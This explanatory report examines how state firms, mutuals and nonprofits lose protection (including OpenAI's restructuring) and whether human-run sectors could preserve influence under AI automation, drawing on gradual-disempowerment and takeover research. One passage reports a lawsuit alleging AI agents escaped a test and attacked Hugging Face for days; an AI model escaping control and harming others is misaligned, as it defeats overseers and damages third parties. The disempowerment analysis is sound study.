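Few supporting organisations have had as much power to preserve jobs as the Chinese state, which owned both the firms and the banks. Yet it withdrew a decades-old guarantee within a few years. Closure was more common than sale. Harrison and colleagues found that nearly 80 per cent of the medium and large state manufacturers of 1998 had disappeared from the official survey by 2013, though some may only have shrunk below its size limit. Privatised firms still operating in 2013 amounted to 13 per cent of the original number.

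### The same owner, a harder budget

A government can also make a firm behave like a private one without selling it. British Steel employed more than 160,000 people in 1980 and just over 50,000 in 1988, when the government sold it. The firm made these cuts while the state still owned it, after ministers had told it to stop making losses.

Harrison and colleagues estimate that the supervision China introduced in 2003 raised state firms' productivity growth by 1.6 percentage points a year. They also found that firms began to improve in the year before privatisation. Counting state-owned firms can therefore overstate how much protection remains. Counts of cooperatives and charities can too, because some cooperatives rely on hired workers and some charities seek the same payments as their for-profit rivals.

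### What a sale adds

Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2005), in *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, followed manufacturers that began under state ownership in four formerly communist countries. Majority privatisation raised total factor productivity by about 15 per cent in Romania, 8 per cent in Hungary and 2 per cent in Ukraine, and lowered it by 3 per cent in Russia. Gains under domestic owners appeared within a year in the first three countries but took five years to emerge in Russia. Sales to foreign investors raised productivity more in all four countries, by 18 to 35 per cent, perhaps because foreign owners brought money, managers and export customers.

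These figures depend on how researchers account for the government's choice of which firms to sell. If it sells the best firms first, privatisation looks more effective than it is. Brown and colleagues compared each firm with its own earlier trend to reduce this problem, but report that the results are sensitive to the method.

Workers in these countries expected to lose their jobs when their firms were privatised. *Does Privatization Hurt Workers?* (Earle, Brown and Telegdy, 2008) found no support for that fear. The only wage losses it found were 3 to 5 per cent, in Hungarian and Russian firms sold to domestic buyers.

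This seems to conflict with the evidence of surplus workers in state firms and the layoffs in China. The likely explanation is that the study compared privatised firms with state-owned firms that were also cutting jobs, because governments had reduced their subsidies. Many firms had probably shed their surplus workers before the sale, as British Steel did. Privatised firms may also have sold more, which would have offset needing fewer workers per unit of output. On this evidence, losing state support was a greater threat to workers' jobs than a change of owner.

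State support can continue after a firm is privatised. Harrison and colleagues compared former state firms in China with firms of similar size, province and industry that had always been private. The former state firms paid 1.14 percentage points less in interest and received slightly more in subsidies. Their debts were also larger, by 19 per cent of a year's output. Their interest costs had risen when they were privatised, but not to the level that other private firms paid.

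Some of this apparent favour may come from the way loans were measured. Harrison and colleagues had no direct record of loans, so they divided interest payments by all current liabilities, which normally include unpaid bills to suppliers. A firm that pays its suppliers late would therefore seem to have a large, cheap loan. The subsidy figures do not have this problem, and before 2008 subsidies also favoured state and former state firms. They were worth 0.8 to 1 per cent of output at state firms, 0.4 to 0.6 per cent at former state firms and about 0.2 per cent at firms that had always been private.

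Privatisation raised state firms' return on assets by about 1.4 percentage points, but their return was still 4.65 points lower than that of similar private firms. Harrison and colleagues calculate that ending the extra support these former state firms still receive would raise their return by another 1.84 points, if that support is what keeps it low.

### Why members vote to convert

The members of a mutual, an organisation that belongs to its customers or workers, can gain personally from ending its shelter. A mutual keeps part of its surplus as reserves, most of which past members paid for. Present members can vote to turn the mutual into a company (demutualisation) and share the value of those reserves among themselves.

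Suppose a mutual savings society has a million members and reserves of £1 billion. Ordinary shareholders would want 8 per cent a year on that money, or £80 million. The society has no shareholders, so it can give members the £80 million in better interest rates, worth £80 a year to each. If the society becomes a bank and gives its members shares worth £1 billion, each gets £1,000 at once.

| Member | Gain if the society converts | Gain if it stays mutual |
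|---|---|---|
| Joined last month and will leave in a year | £1,000 | £80 |
| Will stay for five years | £1,000 | £400 |
| Will stay for 20 years | £1,000 | £1,600 |
| Has not joined yet | Nothing | £80 a year, once a member |

Even someone who plans to stay for 20 years may do better to take the money, because £1,000 invested at 8 per cent pays £80 a year and is still there at the end. Only future members clearly lose, and they have no vote.

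### The end of the converted building societies

British building societies are mutuals that take in savings and lend the money to people buying homes. The Building Societies Act of 1986 let them offer more services and become banks if their members agreed. Abbey National was the first to convert, in 1989. Speculators, known as "carpetbaggers", began opening accounts at other societies to vote for conversion and collect the payout. Co-op News' *The big bang; how demutualisation of building societies failed* objects that the payouts came from reserves built up by members who had since died.

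Six societies floated on the stock market, and several others sold themselves to banks.

| Society | Floated | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | Merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 and joined Lloyds in 2009 |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | The government nationalised it in February 2008 |
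| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | The government took over its mortgages in September 2008 |

None of the six demutualised building societies survived as an independent bank. *The demutualised building societies are no more* (Pack, 2008) quotes a newspaper's verdict that all of them had "either failed or had to be rescued". That is too strong, since Barclays bought Woolwich well before the financial crisis.

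Northern Rock's conversion from a building society to a bank removed a useful restriction. A building society must raise at least half of its funds from its members' savings. As a bank, Northern Rock could borrow as much as it liked from other financial institutions, and it grew very fast. By the summer of 2007, according to the economist Hyun Song Shin, ordinary deposits provided only 23 per cent of its funds. When the other institutions stopped lending, it could not replace the money.

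Most building societies that stayed mutual survived the financial crisis, but mutual ownership did not guarantee safety. The Dunfermline, a Scottish mutual, failed in 2009 after lending too much to property developers.

Managers had argued that a bank could raise capital more easily and enter new markets. This was partly true. Soon after the 1997 conversions, the CFO noted that the new banks found it easier to raise the fixed-term debt needed for fixed-rate mortgages. However, their pre-tax profits had grown by 7 to 20 per cent in a year, compared with 41 per cent at Nationwide, the largest society to stay mutual. Stephens (2001), in *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, concluded that changes in the industry had given societies a choice of strategies, and had forced conversion only where a larger company took over a small society.

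Many members probably ended up worse off from demutualisation. Mutual Interest, a website that campaigns for mutuals, cites a 2005 all-party parliamentary inquiry, which found that worse interest rates had cost the average member more than the windfall within about four years. For a windfall of £1,000, that would be about £250 a year, three times what shareholders require in the example above. The inquiry also found that directors' pay had risen, but this could explain only part of the difference. Customers who moved their savings and mortgages elsewhere would have kept the windfall and avoided the worse rates.

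### Hospitals and health insurers

A nonprofit has no members who can share out its reserves, and the nondistribution constraint stops its managers from taking them. But managers can gain from converting the nonprofit into a for-profit company, through higher salaries, bonuses and shares in the new company. If the company pays less for the nonprofit's assets than they are worth, the company's investors gain the difference.

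The Blue Cross plans were nonprofit health insurers that covered much of the United States. In 1994 their national association began to allow for-profit plans to use the name. Blue Cross of California had already moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, and at first offered little to charity in return. After pressure from regulators and campaigners, it gave assets worth about $3 billion to two new charitable health foundations and stopped being a nonprofit insurer.

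Leemore Dafny (2019) studied Blue Cross insurers that converted from nonprofit to for-profit in 11 states. Where the converting insurer had a large market share, both it and its rivals raised premiums afterwards. This suggests that the nonprofits had been charging less than they could have.

Hospital conversions look less harmful to customers. Karen Joynt and colleagues (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' profit margins improved more, and death rates did not differ significantly. These results support the argument that new owners can rescue a struggling nonprofit with capital and better management. However, a hospital can close an unprofitable ward without its death rate changing.

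### What OpenAI's foundation kept

The largest nonprofit restructuring so far involves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit business in 2019, and in 2024 planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of that business. Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities (in this case "all of humanity"), opened a review. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after she and California's attorney general intervened.

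OpenAI completed the revised plan in October 2025, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the new company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. OpenAI's chair valued the 26 per cent stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Microsoft's stake was 27 per cent, according to *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (Virginia Business, 2025).

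The foundation also kept a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. The two attorneys general secured further conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.
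- At least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must give the foundation reasonable access to its technology and staff without charge.

An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) allows this protection to end, because the foundation's own board may give up the special shares. The foundation must notify the attorney general 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to the loss of its right to appoint directors. That gives the state time to go to court, but the agreement does not explicitly give it a veto.

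Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. A year later, the critical review *OpenAI Report Card* found that only two of the foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. The second of these, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

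Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, for betraying its original mission. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk promised to appeal.

In November California sued both the foundation and the company. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that AI agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face, for about two and a half days. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. The foundation's safety committee has authority over how OpenAI develops and releases models, so if the allegations are true, its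 legal authority did not make the company cautious enough.

The restructuring has made the foundation rich on paper. A tax filing valued its stake and rights to shares at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. It has since approved another $1 billion in grants over eight months, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

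That wealth gives the foundation a reason to want what other shareholders want. If it makes the company give up $100 million in profit for safety, the foundation loses about $26 million through its stake and other investors lose the rest. Those investors cannot vote out the foundation's directors, but they can refuse to put in more money.

### Locks on the door

The surest way to prevent a conversion is to remove the financial gain from it. An asset lock does this by stopping members or managers from taking an organisation's wealth when they sell or convert it. Italian cooperatives that accept certain tax advantages must put part of each year's profit into "indivisible" reserves, which members can never share out. If the cooperative closes or converts, the reserves go to a fund that supports other cooperatives. In the savings society example, an asset lock would cut each member's gain from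 conversion from £1,000 to nothing.

From late 1997, Nationwide took the simpler step of requiring new members to sign away any future windfall to charity, so carpetbaggers had no reason to join. Existing members could still have received a windfall from conversion, which they only narrowly rejected in 1998.

High voting thresholds are a weaker protection, because members still stand to gain from a sale. A British building society that wants to float needs the support of three quarters of the savers who vote, and at least half of all eligible savers must take part. In 1997, well over 90 per cent of the Halifax members who voted chose to convert. Such a threshold is better at blocking a sale that divides the members than one in which they all receive a payout.

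A regulator can block a sale on behalf of people who have no vote on it. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner blocked the $1.37 billion sale of CareFirst, a Blue Cross insurer, to WellPoint. He found that CareFirst's directors had not tried hard enough to get a fair price and had approved large bonuses for executives. But a regulator needs time, money and independence to do this, and a successor may be more willing to approve a sale.

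Legislators can also allow sheltered organisations to give up their protection. In 2016 Italy let its larger cooperative banks become ordinary companies if they paid the state 20 per cent of their net worth, and a bank near Florence did so.

If AI makes human work relatively more expensive, the temptation to convert will grow. Suppose the savings society keeps staff in its branches and so spends £40 million a year more than a rival that uses software. A buyer who replaced the staff without improving customers' rates would gain that amount each year, which is worth £500 million to an investor who wants an 8 per cent return. The possible payout would rise from £1,000 to £1,500 a member. To remove the temptation entirely, the lock would have to cover the full sale price, not just the old reserves.

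No asset lock protects the jobs themselves, because a cooperative can replace its retiring members with machines without touching the reserves.

### Buying it back

Some organisations have returned to public ownership. Paris took back its water supply in 2010, when its contracts with two private companies ended, and cut the price by 8 per cent the following year. Britain began to take over its remaining private passenger train operators in 2025, as their contracts expired or the government became able to end them. The public already owned the Paris water pipes and the British tracks, so neither government had to buy a whole industry. Buying shares is more expensive. France paid nearly 10 billion euros for the last 16 per cent of the electricity company EDF, which it has owned outright since 2023.

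Mutual ownership can also return. Northern Rock left the mutual sector in 1997, and the British government sold part of it to Virgin Money in 2012. Nationwide, a building society, bought Virgin Money in 2024, so some of Northern Rock's former business is mutually owned again.

A government that buys back a company gets it as its last owners left it. If they replaced the dispatchers and clerks with software, the government must recruit and train new people before it can run the service with human staff, and the former employees may have retired or forgotten much of what they knew.

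## Would sheltered human-run sectors give people real influence?

If a school system or a cooperative keeps its protection and its human staff while machines take over most other work, its staff would still have jobs, but they might have little say over their government or the wider economy. How much say they would have depends on why governments and companies pay attention to ordinary people now.

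### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people fairly well because they could not run without them. A company that treats its workers badly enough loses them, and a government that impoverishes its citizens has less to tax. This dependence protects people even when those in charge are selfish. If machines can do the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments lose that reason to look after people, and competition gives them a reason to stop consulting people.

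History offers some support for this. As von Knebel (2026) explains in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on the rise of democracy, rulers needed soldiers, taxes and educated workers. Giving soldiers political rights made it easier to raise large armies, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. People also wanted the vote in return for the higher taxes that wars required. By the late nineteenth century, British and American employers needed a better-educated workforce, which made public schooling more attractive to the rich. Von Knebel is less sure of this last point, because schooling took decades to pay off and did little for any one factory owner.

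The review concentrates on transitions that rulers began or helped along and leaves out revolutions, which favours explanations based on what rulers needed. Governments do still depend on working people for money, though. Taxes on employment raised just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain, according to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*

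Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure their basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment. Suppose a family's income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold. The family can buy twice as many manufactured goods, but its share of all income has fallen by nine tenths. If it rents its home and companies want the land for data centres, it may be unable to afford to stay.

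### Everyone, or everyone without capital?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that humans will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. The critique therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. Its rough guess is that a world in which every human loses power, even though AI systems do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what people want.

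This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is little comfort to people who live on wages. It also makes sheltered sectors more important, because people without capital would need another source of influence.

Another point in the critique is that handing decisions to AI may not be bad. People are often selfish and closed-minded, and an AI system that reliably pursued their interests might govern better than they do. If so, a sector where humans must make the decisions could serve the public worse. But people would need a way to check whether the system was still pursuing their interests, and to replace it if it wasn't.

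Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues leave out organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI displaces will be highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks they may be better placed to organise, but concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood screenwriters did better in 2023, when a strike of nearly five months won them limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. They won partly because the studios still needed their scripts, as the dependence argument would predict.

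Pensions are harder to reconcile with the dependence argument. Democracies pay large pensions to millions of people who no longer work, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. A government can evidently serve people whose labour it doesn't need. But the taxes that fund pensions now come from workers the government still depends on, and those workers have their own reasons to defend the pension system.

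### The comparison with oil states

A government that relies on oil revenue needs less from its citizens. It can keep taxes low and buy support with jobs and public spending, so citizens have less bargaining power. In *Position*, a paper that proposes taxes on the use of AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) expect a similar loss of bargaining power if governments come to raise most of their money from AI capital.

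Researchers disagree about how well the theory fits oil states themselves. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on natural resources was not associated with authoritarian rule. Many of its estimates linked it to less authoritarian rule.

In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) split the same data by period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers. When they counted only countries with oil worth at least 500 dollars a person as oil producers, the others were five times as likely to become democratic.

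Their explanation is that governments did not receive most of the oil money until the 1970s. Before then, seven Western companies controlled much of the trade and kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, just as oil prices soared. The timing fits well, though many of the countries that became democratic after 1980 were in Latin America and eastern Europe and had other reasons to change.

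In a later review, Ross (2015) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus* finds that the effect seems to shrink after accounting for how strong the rule of law already was. The effect disappears in Latin America but persists in the oil-dependent economies of the Middle East and North Africa. These studies mostly concern whether authoritarian states become democratic, so they are weaker evidence that a new source of revenue would undermine an established democracy. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that applies the comparison to AI, objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference.

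AI also differs from oil in that a government can leave oil in the ground for ten years and still sell it, while an AI company that stops investing soon falls behind its competitors. If private companies keep most of the profits from AI, it will more closely resemble the oil industry before the 1970s, a period for which Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy from oil.

Heavy taxes on AI would change that. The more a government raises from AI, the more teachers and nurses it can pay, and the less it depends on taxes from people's work. So the policy that best protects human-run services could also weaken citizens' influence over their government.

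Kuwait shows what a sheltered human-run sector could look like. About four in five Kuwaiti citizens with jobs work for the government, which pays them mostly out of oil revenue. These secure jobs did not prevent the emir from dissolving the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspending parts of the constitution for up to four years. But Kuwait's parliament had been the most assertive in the Gulf for decades, so dependence on oil money had not ruled out political influence.

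### How sheltered sectors could help

People who work in the same sector are easier to organise than people who sit at home with a government allowance. They have unions, workplaces and a common interest, and in a democracy they have votes. American public schools employ about 3.2 million teachers, equal to roughly 2 per cent of voters in the 2024 presidential election, and many parents would side with them. Politicians notice groups of this size. Dorrell mentions the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who called for a ban on self-driving cars and lorries because they would harm working people.

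Farmers have kept their subsidies for decades although few people still farm, so a group can get its way without being a large part of the economy. But farmers have succeeded mostly on farm policy. A small group can defend its own support much more easily than it can influence how a country regulates AI or whether it goes to war.

Sheltered sectors also keep skills in use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that once essential services depend on AI, people will lose the skills they need to take back command, and switching the systems off will become too disruptive. If a profession stopped training people and its members were evenly spread in age from 25 to 65, half of them would have retired in 20 years and all of them in 40. A hospital that still trained nurses to work without AI would have people who could teach others.

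A working human-run sector would make it more practical to respond late to a loss of influence, because a country could expand something that already existed. This matters because there is disagreement about whether people would respond in time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of influence leaves people time to notice and respond, perhaps with help from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think each step will look sensible and that people will find it very hard to go back.

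The same sector could take over some essential work if AI systems failed or people no longer trusted them. Its suppliers would also have to keep operating. A school with human teachers would still have to close if its electricity, payroll and food deliveries all depended on the AI that had failed.

Human-run organisations also give people something to compare AI with. If every school uses the same AI tutor, parents cannot easily tell whether their children would learn more from a teacher. Keeping human teachers in a tenth of schools would let researchers compare the results, and a politician who wants to bring teachers back could point to schools that still have them.

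### What a sector on outside money can bargain with

A sheltered sector's main weakness is that it depends on money from elsewhere. Suppose a government pays 30 million a year to keep a textile mill open, and the country can import the same cloth. If the weavers strike, the government can withhold the 30 million and buy the cloth abroad. If crane drivers at the country's only large port strike, factories run out of parts within days. Both groups may be equally well organised and paid, but the crane drivers have far more influence because others need their work.

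If AI does most of the productive work, the resources that others need will probably change. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend more on its supply of advanced AI chips and the capability of its AI systems than on its population. A care home has neither chips nor advanced AI systems, so although its staff may do more good than a chip factory, they could not use their work to influence a government unless its leaders cared about the residents.

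The care home's staff may also end up carrying out an AI system's decisions, in which case they would run the home without controlling it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, raises the possibility that such human-AI teams will outcompete purely human ones even when their results reflect human values less well. A sheltered organisation is under less pressure to work this way, but its managers may still choose to, as with the American nonprofit hospitals that adopted AI early.

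Shelter could even reduce people's influence by making them less inclined to protest. Jedlička expects movements against AI to grow if governments do not offer displaced workers redistribution, protected roles or something similar. These measures would probably prevent much suffering, but they would also remove much of the anger that might otherwise force a larger change. Displaced workers who accept protected jobs while they can still threaten to disrupt the economy may have lost that power ten years later.

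### Growing in size and shrinking in share

A sheltered sector can grow every year and still become a very small part of the economy. Suppose it starts with 20 per cent of output and grows by 1 per cent a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 10 per cent. This table measures output at constant prices, using those of the first year.

| | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
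|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered sector's output | 20 | 22 | 24 | 27 |
| Output of the rest of the economy | 80 | 207 | 538 | 1,396 |
| Sheltered sector's share | 20% | 10% | 4% | 2% |

Growth of 10 per cent a year would be extraordinary for a rich country, but Dorrell describes a vision in which AI raises economic growth to between 20 and 30 per cent a year. If the rest of the economy grew by 20 per cent a year, the sheltered sector's share would fall below 1 per cent after 20 years.

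A sheltered sector could keep much more of its share of spending if the cost disease kept raising the relative price of its services. If that price were 5.5 times as high after 20 years, the sector's share would stay at 20 per cent. If it rose to only 2.5 times its starting level, the share would be about 10 per cent. If the cost disease ended, the price might hardly rise, and the share would fall to around 4 per cent.

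Even a sector with 20 per cent of spending could have little power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales follows the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in treating power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Money gives people power in this sense if they can choose how to spend it, but somebody else has already decided to spend most of a school's budget on teaching. Teachers can spend their salaries as they like, but the government controls the budget that pays them. Similarly, large government spending on prisons does not give prisoners much influence.

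For some purposes, the sheltered sector's absolute output matters more than its share. After 20 years, the sector in the table produces 24, almost a quarter of what the entire economy produced at the start. That output could keep the population alive through a long failure of AI systems if it included food, water, medical care and the means to distribute them, but not if it consisted of concerts and handmade furniture. A sector with 4 per cent of output might therefore be very useful as a fallback while having almost no influence in everyday politics.

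### A simulation of institutions that bypass people

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) comes close to studying this question directly. It mathematically models institutions that treat human judgement as slow and expensive. Each time they bypass it, people lose some of the expertise and standing they need to challenge the next decision. In the simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it.

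Sahoo therefore proposes to shelter human decision-making on purpose. Institutions that work on long-term problems would have constitutionally protected budgets, which politicians could change only with a supermajority. The law would reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, even if AI could decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never do it. Regions and generations would each have their own forums, and legal barriers would stop companies from buying political influence. Sahoo accepts that this would waste money and slow government.

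The idea that people need practice at governing is plausible and fits what researchers know about pilots and other operators of automated systems. The estimates in years deserve much less weight, because they come from equations Sahoo chose and not from the record of any real institution. A country would also have to adopt the proposals before people lost much influence, while the public could still write them into a constitution and enforce them.

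The paper deals with government institutions and does not measure how much influence workers in an actual sheltered sector have. Researchers could study this by following groups whose work the economy no longer needed but whose jobs the state kept paying for. German miners and Kuwaiti civil servants are two candidates. It would be particularly useful to know whether such groups influenced decisions unrelated to their own pay.

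### Five tests

The arguments so far suggest five questions to ask about any sheltered sector:

1. Do the people in it make the decisions that matter?
2. Could it run without AI, and could its suppliers?
3. Does the rest of the economy, or the state, need what it does?
4. Who can withdraw its support?
5. Is it large enough to matter?

People in these sectors can use AI and still have real influence. According to *Who's in Charge?*, following an AI system's advice is not disempowering in itself, but it becomes so when it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgements that are not really their own. A head teacher who asks an AI system for three possible timetables, for example, is still in charge if they understand why one is better.

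| Test | Army | Public school system | Worker cooperative | Amish settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do its people decide? | Officers do, under government orders | Partly, within rules set by officials | Yes, by vote | Yes, by vote |
| Could it run without AI? | Yes, but it might lose a war | Yes, if teachers keep their skills | It depends on the trade | Mostly |
| Do others need it? | Yes, until machines can replace soldiers | Yes, while parents work and employers need educated staff | Seldom | No |
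| Who can withdraw support? | The government | The government and voters | Customers, lenders and the members themselves | Customers, lawmakers and courts |
| Is it large enough? | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |

An army has the most obvious influence, because soldiers can refuse to act. When Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government with obedient autonomous weapons would not face that risk. Keeping human soldiers could therefore protect citizens, but military competition makes it difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a modern force without AI would be outmatched, leaving governments little choice but to automate their defence. A country might keep people in the units that operate at home and automate those that face foreign armies. Soldiers can also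 use their power against the public, as in a successful coup, so a human army gives citizens influence only if its members see themselves as citizens too.

A public school system is large, and almost every family deals with it. Its bargaining power depends partly on other people's jobs. When teachers strike, parents have to miss work to look after their children, and employers press the government to settle. If most parents no longer worked, a strike would cause much less disruption. Employers would also have less reason to care about education if they hired few people. Schools would still have a slower influence, since they could teach children to reason, argue and run things without AI, but that would help only if those children later had something to run.

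A worker cooperative does well on the first test, and it may depend less on a single outside supporter than a school does. But most cooperatives are too small to affect the rest of the economy, and their customers can usually buy elsewhere. Cooperatives that control something essential would have more influence. American electric cooperatives, for example, supply power to about 42 million people, and data centres need a lot of power. Customers own these cooperatives, so the influence belongs to households rather than workers, but the cooperatives still show that ordinary people can own infrastructure that AI companies need. Members would have to resist selling that infrastructure, and governments could override them if the electricity became important enough.

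An Amish settlement passes the first two tests more clearly than any of the others. It relies on outside customers and hospitals, but it could keep farming and building for some time if AI systems failed. However, few people elsewhere depend on it, many Amish do not vote, and only about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada is Amish. At last year's growth rate of 2.5 per cent, there would be about 5 million Amish in a century, fewer people than Denmark has now. Although they have a good deal of control over their own lives, they would have almost no control over a government that wanted their land.
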